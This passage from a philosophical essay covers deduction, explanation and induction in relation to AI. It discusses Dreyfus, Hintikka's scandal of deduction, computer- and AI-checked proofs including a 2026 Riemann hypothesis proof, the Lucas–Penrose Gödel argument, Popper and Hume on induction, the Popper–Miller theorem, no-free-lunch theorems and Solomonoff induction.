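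Language models make Dreyfus's position harder to defend than the discussion so far suggests. If someone tells a model that a lamp won't come on, it will suggest the bulb, the fuse and a power cut. It learned in training which facts matter to lamps, without anyone writing it a rule. Dreyfus also wrote that nobody knew how to begin building a machine that could take dictation from any speaker, because people hear the same sounds differently depending on what they expect. Ordinary phones now do this using digital computers, whereas Dreyfus had expected such progress to wait for machines "of an entirely different sort".

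Dreyfus confused the rules a machine runs on with rules for handling everyday situations. A neural network follows explicit rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but none of them has to be about bulbs or relevance. Dreyfus was right that people couldn't write down the rules for handling everyday situations, but it didn't follow that a machine running on explicit rules couldn't learn to handle them. His defenders can still say that language models learn from text by people who have bodies and use lamps, so the models get from those people a sense of relevance they couldn't have acquired alone. That may be true of where the ability comes from, but Dreyfus had denied that a digital computer could have it.

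### Whether deduction can teach anything new

There is also an old doubt about whether anyone can learn something by deriving a conclusion that the premises already contain. In the 1950s Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap made this doubt precise by defining the information in a statement in terms of the possibilities it rules out. A valid conclusion rules out nothing that the premises hadn't already ruled out, so by this measure it adds no information. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction.

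It is a scandal because people obviously do learn from deductions. The classification of finite simple groups is an example. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways of turning a cube so that it looks the same as before. Performing any two in a row gives another member of the collection, and each can be undone by a member of the collection. Simple groups are the ones that don't break down into smaller factors. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), it follows from this short definition that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Nobody could have seen this just by reading the definition, and the original proof took about a hundred mathematicians and 15,000 pages.

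Hintikka's solution was that a deduction gives new information when it brings in objects that the premises don't mention. For example, to prove that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, schoolchildren usually draw a line down the middle, which the premises don't mention, and compare the two halves. In his view, deductions that bring in no new objects, including all those that use only "and", "or", "not" and "if", give no new information.

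A proof can be surprising without introducing a new object. In the late 1950s, Herbert Gelernter's geometry program proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal without adding a line, by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. If AB equals AC in triangle ABC, then ABC and ACB have two matching sides with the same angle between them, so they are congruent, and the angle at B equals the angle at C. One leading researcher hailed this as a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years, until Dreyfus pointed out that Pappus had found it around 300 AD. Many people find it more surprising than the proof that adds a line.

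Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi argued in 2009 that even the simplest logic can be informative. A puzzle by Hector Levesque illustrates their idea. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people who try the puzzle say there is no way to tell. If Anne is married, she is a married person looking at George, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

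To solve the puzzle, we have to suppose something that isn't in the premises and later drop it. D'Agostino and Floridi measure how informative a deduction is by how deeply these temporary suppositions must be nested. The lamp proof needs no suppositions. A computer can find deductions fairly quickly if nesting is limited to a fixed depth, but the work grows as the limit rises. This seems a better answer than Hintikka's, because it relates what we can learn from a deduction to how hard the deduction is to find. The premises contain the conclusion only in the sense that a reasoner with unlimited resources, which no person or computer has, would already know it.

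### Whether a proof explains

Learning that a theorem is true still isn't the same as learning why. Take the formula for adding the numbers from 1 to n, which is n(n + 1)/2. One proof checks that the formula works for n = 1, then shows that if it works for any number it works for the next. (Mathematicians call this mathematical induction, but it is a form of deduction.) Another proof writes the sum forwards, with the same sum backwards underneath:

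1 + 2 + … + n
n + (n − 1) + … + 1

Each column adds up to n + 1 and there are n columns, so twice the sum is n(n + 1).

Both proofs are valid, but the second gives a much better answer to a what-if question. If we add only the odd numbers from 1 to 2n − 1, each column adds up to 2n, there are still n columns, and the sum is n². The first proof doesn't show this, because it can only confirm a formula that someone has already guessed. The philosopher Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that a proof is explanatory when it relies on some feature of the case and we can see how the theorem changes when we change that feature. As with the flagpole, a deduction can be valid without explaining its conclusion.

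Mathematicians had recently begun to argue about a proof that seemed to explain very little. The four-colour theorem states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, Armin's father, proved it with a computer. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour, and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one arrangement of countries from a list of more than a thousand. For each arrangement, the computer checked that an even smaller map would then need five colours, which is a contradiction.

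No person could do all the checking by hand. Fukui recounts that the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko thought accepting the proof let an empirical element into mathematics, since it meant trusting that a machine had worked properly. Georges Gonthier largely answered this worry in 2005 by completing a version that a computer could check in full using a kernel, a small program that only verifies individual steps of logic.

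But Gonthier's version doesn't make it any clearer why four colours are enough. A map on the surface of a doughnut can need seven, and the list of arrangements does little to explain why the number changes. The mathematician William Thurston thought the controversy came from people wanting to understand the theorem, rather than from doubt about whether it was true. He held that mathematicians produce human understanding. Still, anyone can follow the proof's argument about the smallest map, and only the reason why every arrangement passes the check stays hidden.

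### AI-generated proofs in 2026

By late 2026 the dispute extended beyond one unusual theorem. In October the company Axiom Math released the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Axiom reports that most of the errors they found in the published arguments were minor, but 34 departures from the record were noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoid the problem by an alternative route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Mathematicians had relied on the classification for decades, although, as Fukui notes, no referee had ever read the whole proof.

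On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. It limits how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a simple formula. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. A written version would be 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

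Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

- that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis;
- that the code compiles;
- that it proves exactly that statement;
- that several independent kernels accept the proof.

A computer can do the last three but not the first, because no derivation can show that a string of symbols expresses what Bernhard Riemann had in mind. Experts in Lean and number theory therefore had to vet the statement. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. His second kernel checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and results without an error.

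Lean's kernel is a purely deductive algorithm, but it didn't find the proof. Alpöge started from an analogy with an argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a different setting, and no rule of logic guarantees that an argument will carry over. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. Claude's suggestions were also guesses, based on what it had learned from examples. People and a language model made guesses and the kernel rejected those that failed, a process closer to Popper's conjecture and refutation than to a program mechanically deriving consequences.

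The limits on deduction matter less than they once seemed to, because good guesses, including guesses about which parts of mathematics are relevant, cut down the search. Undecidability still rules out a method that settles every case, but it doesn't stop anyone from finding a proof that exists.

Whether anybody understands the proof is a separate question. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release something he didn't fully understand. Persiflage (2026) disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theorist's blog, arguing that Conrad's attitude belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Now that a proof can exist without that understanding, Persiflage says, mathematicians can start trying to read what Alpöge found. Both want the proof to be understood, but they disagree about whether that has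 to happen before publication. The organisers of STOC 2027, a theoretical computer science conference, now require an author to explain the work, which would be odd if a correct proof were enough evidence that its author understood it.

People have begun to explain the result. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version about 150 times shorter, again written with Claude. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't prove them. The original method also covers a whole family of functions related to Riemann's, which suggests that it works for some general reason that people could find.

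Some mathematical facts may not have a good explanation. Perhaps four colours are enough to colour any map only because a thousand separate cases happen to work out. Christiano (2026), in *Explaining computational phenomena*, states a precise version of the opposite conjecture, that every surprising computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He draws on the history of mathematics to argue that people might also find these explanations efficiently. The Riemann hypothesis will be a good test. On 2 December, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation meant for people to read, but it still does not derive one essential bound.

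## Gödel's theorem and the claim that understanding is not algorithmic

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that human understanding isn't an algorithm. Their argument relies on the incompleteness theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931. They claimed that for any computer, there is a truth of arithmetic that people can see and the computer can't prove.

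### How to build a sentence that a system can't prove

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a computer to check any proof. The standard example, Peano arithmetic, has axioms about 0, addition, multiplication and the step from each whole number to the next. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that if a formal system F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, there is a statement about whole numbers that F can neither prove nor disprove. Either that statement or its negation is true, so F cannot prove every truth about whole numbers.

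This doesn't conflict with Gödel's completeness theorem, because the statement F cannot prove doesn't follow from the axioms. It is true of the ordinary whole numbers but false in some other interpretation in which the axioms also hold.

Gödel found the statement by turning facts about proofs into facts about numbers. Give each symbol of F a number, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". The formula "0 = 0" then becomes 1, 2, 1. Using these as exponents of the first three primes gives a single code number, 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Since 90 has only one prime factorization, anyone can recover the formula from it. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a code number too. *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995) explains that a mechanical check can decide whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another. F can therefore express this relation in the language of arithmetic.

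Now take a formula with a gap, marked x:

No number is the code of a proof of the sentence made by putting x in the gap of formula number x.

This formula has a code number of its own, say n. Putting n in the gap gives the sentence G:

No number is the code of a proof of the sentence made by putting n in the gap of formula number n.

Putting n in the gap of formula number n gives G itself, so G is true exactly when F can't prove G.

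Suppose F did prove G. Some number would be the code of that proof, F could confirm this by calculation, and it would then prove the opposite of G as well. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G, which means that G is true. (Showing that F can't disprove G takes a slightly stronger assumption, which Barkley Rosser later avoided by using a different sentence.)

This reasoning can also be formalized in F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that F is consistent, it could derive G. A consistent F therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

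### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

To apply the theorem to machines, Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, first connected them with formal systems. A machine has a finite number of parts and so a finite number of types of operation, and someone could write each type down as a rule of inference. Whatever the machine can produce as true then corresponds to what some formal system can prove. Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline it goes:

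1. Suppose that F captures a mathematician's ability, so that F proves exactly the statements of arithmetic that the mathematician could establish.
2. The mathematician can see that F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, and therefore that it is consistent.
3. So the mathematician can see that G is true.
4. F can't prove G.
5. So F didn't capture the mathematician's ability after all.

Since F could be any formal system, no program would capture what mathematicians can do.

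Lucas compares this to a game in which his opponent moves first by naming a particular machine, and he then finds a truth it can't prove. The opponent may add that truth as an axiom, but the enlarged system has a new G. Even a program that keeps adding these sentences forever follows a finite rule, so the theorem applies to it too. Turing had objected that a person can beat only one machine at a time. Lucas answers that this is enough, because anyone who claims the mind is a machine must mean some particular machine.

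### Whether a mathematician can see that F is consistent

Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove this conditional statement too. Hilary Putnam made this criticism in 1960 of Ernest Nagel and James Newman's earlier version of the argument. A person does better than F only by knowing that F is consistent. Most mathematicians would say they know that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because its axioms seem plainly true. But a system that captured everything a mathematician could ever establish might be far harder to assess.

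Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of adding the Riemann hypothesis to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If the hypothesis were false, a finite calculation could reveal it, so Peano arithmetic could disprove it and the enlarged system would be inconsistent. The system is therefore consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was. Mathematicians now know from Alpöge's proof, not from looking at the axioms.

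No program can determine, for every formal system, whether it is consistent. Lucas and Penrose could say that an idealised mathematician would always find out eventually, but this assumes that people surpass machines, which their argument was meant to prove.

No one knows which F describes them, either. Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that a person might be a machine without being able to know which one. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) adds that F might look nothing like logic and could be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the program, and nobody could tell by inspecting them whether they were valid. Language models make this easier to imagine, because an engineer can look up every parameter of a model without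 being able to tell whether it accepts only true statements about arithmetic.

If neuroscientists scanned a mathematician's brain and told her which F she was, she would be relying on outside information. Chalmers points out that this causes no contradiction, because F could use outside information too.

Penrose (1996) accepts that people might follow an algorithm they can't know, but thinks it implausible. He says his argument concerns the methods that mathematicians share and can explain to one another, not anyone's private algorithm. He made the same objection to the roboticist Hans Moravec's joke sentence, "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Everyone except Penrose can believe it without making a mistake, yet nobody would conclude that Penrose is less capable than everyone else. Penrose also doubts that natural selection could have produced an unfathomable algorithm that is reliable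 about mathematics far beyond the usual axioms of set theory, since such mathematics didn't help our ancestors survive. He argues that if engineers created a mathematical robot by training it, they would at least know the training procedure.

Mathematicians can explain each step of a proof, but they can't describe the process in their brains that makes a step seem convincing. The point about training looks weak now that people train such systems. AI companies know how they trained their models, but this doesn't tell them whether everything a model accepts is true. Natural selection is harder to judge, but training on text and on problems with known answers has produced models that solve previously unsolved problems. So a process can produce mathematical ability well beyond the cases that shaped it.

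*Provability of Consistency* (2026) challenges the argument's premise that a machine cannot prove its own consistency. It distinguishes the single sentence that Gödel used to express consistency from the consistency that David Hilbert wanted to prove, which concerns the derivations a system actually produces. It argues that Peano arithmetic can verify its own consistency in Hilbert's sense. Gödel's theorem still holds, and Lucas could insist that people see the truth of the single sentence, but he would have to show that they can do so for a system that captures their whole mathematical ability.

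### Whether human reasoning is consistent

In ordinary logic an inconsistent system proves every statement, including G, so Gödel's theorem sets no limit on it. Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people are inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that people who notice a contradiction give up some belief, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He considered people fallible rather than inconsistent. Penrose similarly says that mathematicians can correct their errors, such as Alfred Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem, and that he is concerned with what they could establish in principle.

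That seems fair, but machines can correct themselves too. The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that would adopt unproved statements provisionally and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas answered that if the machine follows definite rules for doing this, Gödel's method applies to those rules.

His answer works only if some program can list exactly the statements that the machine ends up accepting. A machine could assume of each program that it will run for ever, and withdraw that assumption if the program stops. It would revise its answer at most once for each program and eventually be right about all of them. Yet it follows from Turing's work that no program can list exactly the programs that run for ever. So a machine that can revise its answers can end up accepting a set of statements that no formal system generates exactly. The machine described here would even accept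 G for any consistent F, since G amounts to the claim that a program searching for a proof of G in F will never stop.

Lucas would say that this machine is only guessing, while he can see that G is true. But he admits that there is no absolute proof that arithmetic is consistent, and that mathematicians would have to start again if they found a contradiction. His belief has much better support than the machine's guess, but he too would withdraw it if it turned out to be wrong.

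### Penrose's second argument

Chalmers thought another argument in *Shadows of the Mind* was harder to answer, because the mathematician doesn't have to inspect F. She only supposes that F captures her methods. She trusts her methods, so on that supposition F is sound, and so is F′, the system consisting of F and the statement "F captures my methods". It follows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. F′ can't prove this sentence, but she has derived it using only her methods and the supposition, which are all that F′ contains, so F can't capture her methods.

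Chalmers blames the reasoner's certainty that her own methods are sound, because that certainty leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a machine. Let S be her sentence "I will never be certain of S". If she were certain of S, it would be false. So if all her certainties are true, she is never certain of S, and S is true. But if she is also certain that all her certainties are true, she can follow this reasoning and become certain of S, which makes S false.

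Penrose replied that, for his argument to work, she has to be certain only about statements that a particular computation never stops, and that a sentence like S isn't such a statement. This may avoid Chalmers's contradiction, but it hasn't rescued the argument. In *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, Stern found that no consistent theory of truth and provability allows a straightforward formal version of it. Stern found a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but considers the resulting argument implausible.

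### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more cautious. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are problems about whole-number solutions to equations that the mind can never solve. He allowed that both might be true.

To prove this disjunction, suppose that some machine proves exactly what the human mind could ever prove, and that the mind proves only truths. The machine is then consistent, so there is a truth it can't prove. It can't prove the negation either, because the negation is false. The mind can prove only what the machine proves, so it can never settle the question.

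"The human mind" here is an extreme idealisation. Koellner grants it knowledge of every truth of first-order logic, although most of these contain more symbols than the observable universe has particles. He does this to give Lucas and Penrose every advantage, and states explicit axioms about what such a mind can prove. William Reinhardt showed that Gödel's disjunction follows from these axioms, and that the mind can't know that it matches any particular machine. But Timothy Carlson proved that the axioms allow the mind to know that it matches some machine, just as someone can know that a person in a large crowd shares their birthday without knowing who. Lucas and Penrose had good reasons for thinking that we can't identify the machine we are, but those reasons don't show that we aren't a machine.

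According to Koellner, Gödel was convinced that the mind is not a machine and that it can solve every mathematical problem, but he didn't think he could prove either claim. Feferman quotes George Boolos's objection to the disjunction, which is that it isn't obvious what it means to call the human mind, or even one person's mind, a finite machine. Avron (2020) disputes that philosophers broadly agree on the disjunction, and lists six works that criticise it.

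### What the argument would show about understanding

If Lucas and Penrose were right, no program could match everything that mathematicians can produce. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) therefore classes their argument among objections about inputs and outputs. Their claim is bolder than Searle's, since he accepts that a program might answer every question as well as a person and still understand nothing.

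The argument would show much less about explanatory understanding. To answer Chalmers, Penrose imagines a system that identifies every computation that never stops and makes no mistakes, which no program could do. Yet the system might be unable to explain why any of its answers is true, like an oracle that gives only numbers. So doing something no algorithm can do isn't enough for understanding. The argument also gives no reason to think that a person needs a non-algorithmic ability to explain why a flagpole's shadow is ten metres long.

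Recent AI proofs don't refute the argument, because Lucas allowed that a machine could imitate any particular piece of human thinking, though not all of it. But recent AI does count against what some sceptics expected of computers. In 1996 Penrose didn't believe that a computer-controlled robot could hold an easy, intelligent-sounding conversation. Feferman, who rejected Penrose's argument but also doubted that the mind is a computer, wrote that mathematicians find proofs through heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, and that machines can't share the understanding this requires. Language models now hold such conversations and find new proofs.

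People who write about AI and mathematics now tend to use Gödel for other purposes, or to object to AI proofs on other grounds. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) studies limits on AI reasoning in light of his results, but does not aim to separate AI from human reasoning. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. They complain that AI reached the Riemann hypothesis without providing any insight. Gödel's theorem can't settle whether they are right, because it concerns only which sentences a system can prove.

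## Prediction by deduction and prediction by induction

A program can settle a question about numbers by proof alone, but it needs observations to predict where a planet will be next week or whether a storm will reach the coast. It can combine the observations with a physical law and deduce what will happen, or it can find a pattern in them and extend it. For a planet on a simple orbit, both calculations are short enough to do by hand.

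### Two ways to predict a planet

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun at the point (0, 0). We choose units in which GM, the gravitational constant times the sun's mass, is 1, and record the planet's position every 0.2 units of time. Its last two positions were (0.98007, −0.19867) and (1, 0).

Newton's laws give the next one. With no force on it, the planet would repeat its last step and arrive at (1.01993, 0.19867). But the sun pulls it inwards with an acceleration of GM/r², which is 1 here. Compared with repeating the last step, this moves the planet towards the sun by the acceleration times the square of the time step, which is 1 × 0.2² = 0.04. So the next position is

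x = 1.01993 − 0.04 = 0.97993
y = 0.19867

The true position is (0.98007, 0.19867). The small error in x comes from holding the pull constant during each step, although its direction changes as the planet moves. Shorter steps reduce the error.

We can also predict the position without mentioning gravity. An ellipse around the sun has an equation of the form

ax² + bxy + cy² + dx + ey = 1

and five past positions are enough to determine the five numbers. Here a and c come out as 1 and the others as 0, which gives the circle x² + y² = 1. The past positions are 0.2 radians apart along this circle, or about 11.5 degrees, so we go another 0.2 radians and reach (0.98007, 0.19867). This is correct to five decimal places. (On a longer, thinner ellipse the planet speeds up near the sun, so we would have to fit that pattern too.)

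The ellipse gives the better prediction, but only the Newtonian calculation gives a reason for its prediction, namely that the sun pulls the planet off a straight line. The calculation can also be used to predict what would happen under different conditions. If a planet passed through the same two positions around a sun twice as heavy, the pull would move it by 0.08 instead of 0.04, and x would be about 0.94. Someone who only fits ellipses would have to observe more positions on the new orbit before making a prediction.

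As with the flagpole, deducing the planet's position doesn't by itself explain why the planet is there. The same equation also gives the planet's previous position from its current and next ones, but where the planet went later isn't the reason for where it was before.

### Hume's problem and Popper's answer

The Newtonian calculation works only if gravity behaves in the next time step as it has in the past. David Hume asked what reason anyone could have to believe such a thing. Bread has always nourished me, he wrote, but does it follow that other bread will nourish me tomorrow? To infer this, we must assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, or, in Hume's words, that "the course of nature continues always uniformly the same".

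The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains why it is hard to defend the assumption that nature will stay uniform. We can't prove it by deduction, because there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change. We also can't support it by pointing out that nature has been uniform so far, because inferring the future from the past already assumes that nature will stay uniform.

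Hume accepted that people make these inferences but denied that reasoning justifies them. Bertrand Russell thought that if the problem has no solution, "there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity" (quoted in Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026, *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*). The problem applies to both predictions of the planet, including the Newtonian one, which looks safer because its last step is a deduction. Its premise is a law about all times and places, and we have observed only some of them.

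Karl Popper agreed with Hume that nothing justifies induction, and concluded that science doesn't use it. In his view, scientists guess a law, deduce what it predicts and check the prediction. One wrong prediction can count against the law, even though no number of correct ones can prove it. For example, if the planet is observed at (1.02, 0.20), we can deduce that either Newton's laws are false or something else is affecting the planet.

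It can be hard to tell what a wrong prediction refutes. By the 1820s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. They kept Newton's law, guessed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 found Neptune. Mercury also strayed, but the unseen planet they looked for didn't exist, and Einstein's new theory of gravity eventually explained the difference.

A more serious difficulty is deciding which theory to rely on tomorrow. Engineers launching a space probe want a reason to expect that Newton's law will still work. Popper said they could have no good reason to expect the theory they choose to succeed in practice, although he thought it rational to choose the one that had best survived criticism. But the theory that gravity follows Newton's law until midnight and then stops has survived the same tests as Newton's. A follower of Popper can call it a bad explanation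 because nothing in it accounts for the change at midnight. This is a good criticism, but unless such arbitrary changes are rare in nature, it gives engineers no reason to expect the probe to work. The assumption that they are rare is close to what Hume asked us to justify.

### Machine learning as guessing

Popper rejected induction. Learning programs might seem to refute him, since they take in examples and produce rules that work on new cases. The philosopher Donald Gillies thought that successes in AI did cast doubt on Popper's position. David Miller, who worked with Popper for many years and defends a strict version of his view, disagrees in *Machine Guessing*, a paper he first gave in Moscow in 2011.

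Miller's main argument is that experience doesn't determine how to generalise from it. Suppose a child eats a red berry from a hedge on a Tuesday and becomes ill. She could conclude that she should avoid red food, berries, that hedge or eating on Tuesdays. Even if she is sure there is some regularity, the experience doesn't show which one is right, so she has to make or inherit a guess. Repeating the experience doesn't solve this, because she has to decide which features matter before she can say that the same thing has happened twice.

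The same goes for the ellipse, since countless wavy curves pass through any five points. We predicted the planet correctly because we had decided to fit an ellipse before looking at the numbers. Miller therefore regards a learning program's rules for producing hypotheses as guesses too. He accepts that learning machines may be "an impressive engineering feat", but he thinks they do nothing to solve Hume's problem.

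*Induction, Popper, and machine learning* describes the training of a neural network as two loops of trial and error. The inner loop repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, and in the outer loop engineers try different settings for the whole process. The paper accepts that statistical induction exists, but only as a source of useful rules of thumb within the range of the sample. For example, a careful random sample of European swans in the sixteenth century would have been 100% white, because the black ones were in Australia.

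This description stretches the idea of trial and error, since the paper applies it to any process that generates and selects candidates, however it generates them. In backpropagation, the training examples determine which way to adjust every parameter, so they help produce the next guess as well as reject the last one. Miller, however, says that experience has no power to suggest hypotheses. He could reply that the examples help produce guesses only after someone has chosen a network and a measure of error. This is true and supports his view that learning can't start from data alone, but once that choice is made, the data do much more than eliminate mistakes.

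### The Popper–Miller theorem

Some philosophers hope to justify induction with probabilities instead of certainties. They usually rely on Bayes's theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis h after someone learns the evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

If h entails e, then P(e | h) is 1, and learning e raises the probability of h unless e was already certain. This increase looks like learning from experience.

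Popper objected that Bayesian updating leaves the order of the hypotheses unchanged. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with two hypotheses, that all swans are white and that all swans are black except in Raleigh, North Carolina, where they are white. Someone who looks only in Raleigh will find white swans, as both hypotheses predict. If the hypotheses start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the probability of the evidence is 0.5, their probabilities rise to 0.6 and 0.2. The first is still three times as probable as the second, however many white swans the person finds there.

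*Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) concludes from this argument that probability can't favour a sensible generalisation over a perverse one. But looking at swans in another city would separate the two hypotheses. As long as both predict the same observations, Popper's method can't separate them either, because any observation that refutes one also refutes the other. The argument does establish that a preference between them must come from something other than the evidence collected in Raleigh.

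*A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (Popper and Miller, *Nature*, 1983) gives a more surprising argument. Any hypothesis h is equivalent to two statements taken together, "h or e" and "h or not-e". If both are true, h must be true, because e and not-e can't both be. Popper and Miller proved that learning e never raises the probability of "h or not-e".

We can check this with a card drawn at random from ten cards numbered 1 to 10. Let e be "the card is even" and h be "the card is 2 or 4". Then P(e) = 0.5, P(h) = 0.2, and h entails e.

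| Statement | Cards that make it true | Before learning e | After learning e |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 2, 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| h or e | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| h or not-e | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The probability of the hypothesis rises by 0.2, which is the sum of a rise of 0.5 for "h or e" and a fall of 0.3 for "h or not-e". Learning e never makes "h or not-e" more probable, in this example or any other. That statement is false only if e is true and h is false, which has probability P(e) × P(not-h | e) before we learn e. Once we know e, the probability becomes P(not-h | e), which can't be smaller.

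Popper and Miller took "h or e" to be the part of a hypothesis h that follows deductively from the evidence e, and "h or not-e" to be everything in h that goes beyond e. Except in extreme cases, the evidence counts against the second part, so they concluded that all probabilistic support is deductive. They called this result "completely devastating" to the idea of inductive probability.

Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but many Bayesians reject the interpretation. In *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, Eells (1988) compares two cases. Learning the evidence raises the probability of "h or e" by 0.3 in the first case and by 0.1 in the second. It lowers the probability of "h or not-e" by 0.2 in both, so the probability of the hypothesis rises by 0.1 in the first case and falls by 0.1 in the second. The logical relations between hypothesis and evidence are the same in both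 cases, so the difference can't be purely deductive. Eells adds that deductive support doesn't come in degrees, because evidence either guarantees a statement or doesn't.

Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* disputes the claim that "h or not-e" is all of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. In the card example, the hypothesis that the card is 2 or 4 implies that it is 2, 3 or 4. This weaker statement goes beyond the evidence that the card is even, but it doesn't follow from "h or not-e", which would also be true if the card were 7. Learning that the card is even raises the weaker statement's probability from 0.3 to 0.4. Popper and Miller replied to examples of this kind that the evidence always has some deductive connection with any statement it makes more probable. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the whole increase is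 deductive.

Popper also had a simpler reason to distrust high probabilities. "The card is 2 or 4" is more informative than "the card is even", and therefore less probable. A scientist who wanted only probable theories would choose vague ones. Martin and colleagues consider this criticism far less controversial than the theorem. The criticism is a good reason not to aim for high probability alone, but an engineer choosing between two equally informative forecasts still wants the more probable one.

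### No free lunch

Suppose someone is about to test three copper wires, each of which will either conduct electricity or not, and starts by assigning equal probability to all eight possible patterns of results. If the first two wires conduct, two patterns remain, and the probability that the third wire conducts is still 1/2, so the first two results provide no information about the third.

Suppose instead that the number of conducting wires is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The pattern in which all three conduct has a probability of 1/4. The three patterns with exactly two conducting wires split a probability of 1/4 equally, so each has a probability of 1/12. If the first two wires conduct, the third is therefore three times as likely to conduct as not, a probability of 3/4. This agrees with Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) for another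 success after n successes in a row.

Only the second assumption allows us to learn from experience, although both sound neutral. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) generalises the first case. As Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, no learning algorithm does better on average than any other if any rule at all could have produced the data. An algorithm that does well on some problems must do badly on others. It learns well only where its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others, suits the problem.

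The no-free-lunch theorems sound like Hume's problem of induction in mathematical form, but they needn't make all learning equally unjustified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, point out that many standard algorithms use both data and a model supplied by the user, such as the assumption that orbits are ellipses. We can show that such an algorithm learns well if the model is right. This justifies the algorithm relative to the model, but doesn't answer Hume's question of what justifies the model itself.

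The philosopher Gerhard Schurz proposes following whichever prediction methods have done best so far. Wolpert (2023), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, agrees that such "free lunches" exist, which exploit correlations between the errors of different methods. But he rejects Schurz's preference for treating frequencies, rather than patterns, as equally likely, because that preference conflicts with thousands of experiments in statistical physics.

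### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a bias broad enough to cover every pattern a computer can produce. His method considers all possible programs and keeps those whose output begins with the data so far. A program that is L bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict the next symbol, for each candidate, the method adds up the weights of the programs that print it.

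Suppose the data are 0101010101. One program prints "01" forever, and another prints these ten digits and then only zeros. If the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight is about a million times smaller, so the method gives a high probability that the next two digits will be 01. Solomonoff proved that if some program can compute the probabilities behind the data, his method's predictions converge on those probabilities, and the total expected error has an upper bound that depends on the length of the shortest such program.

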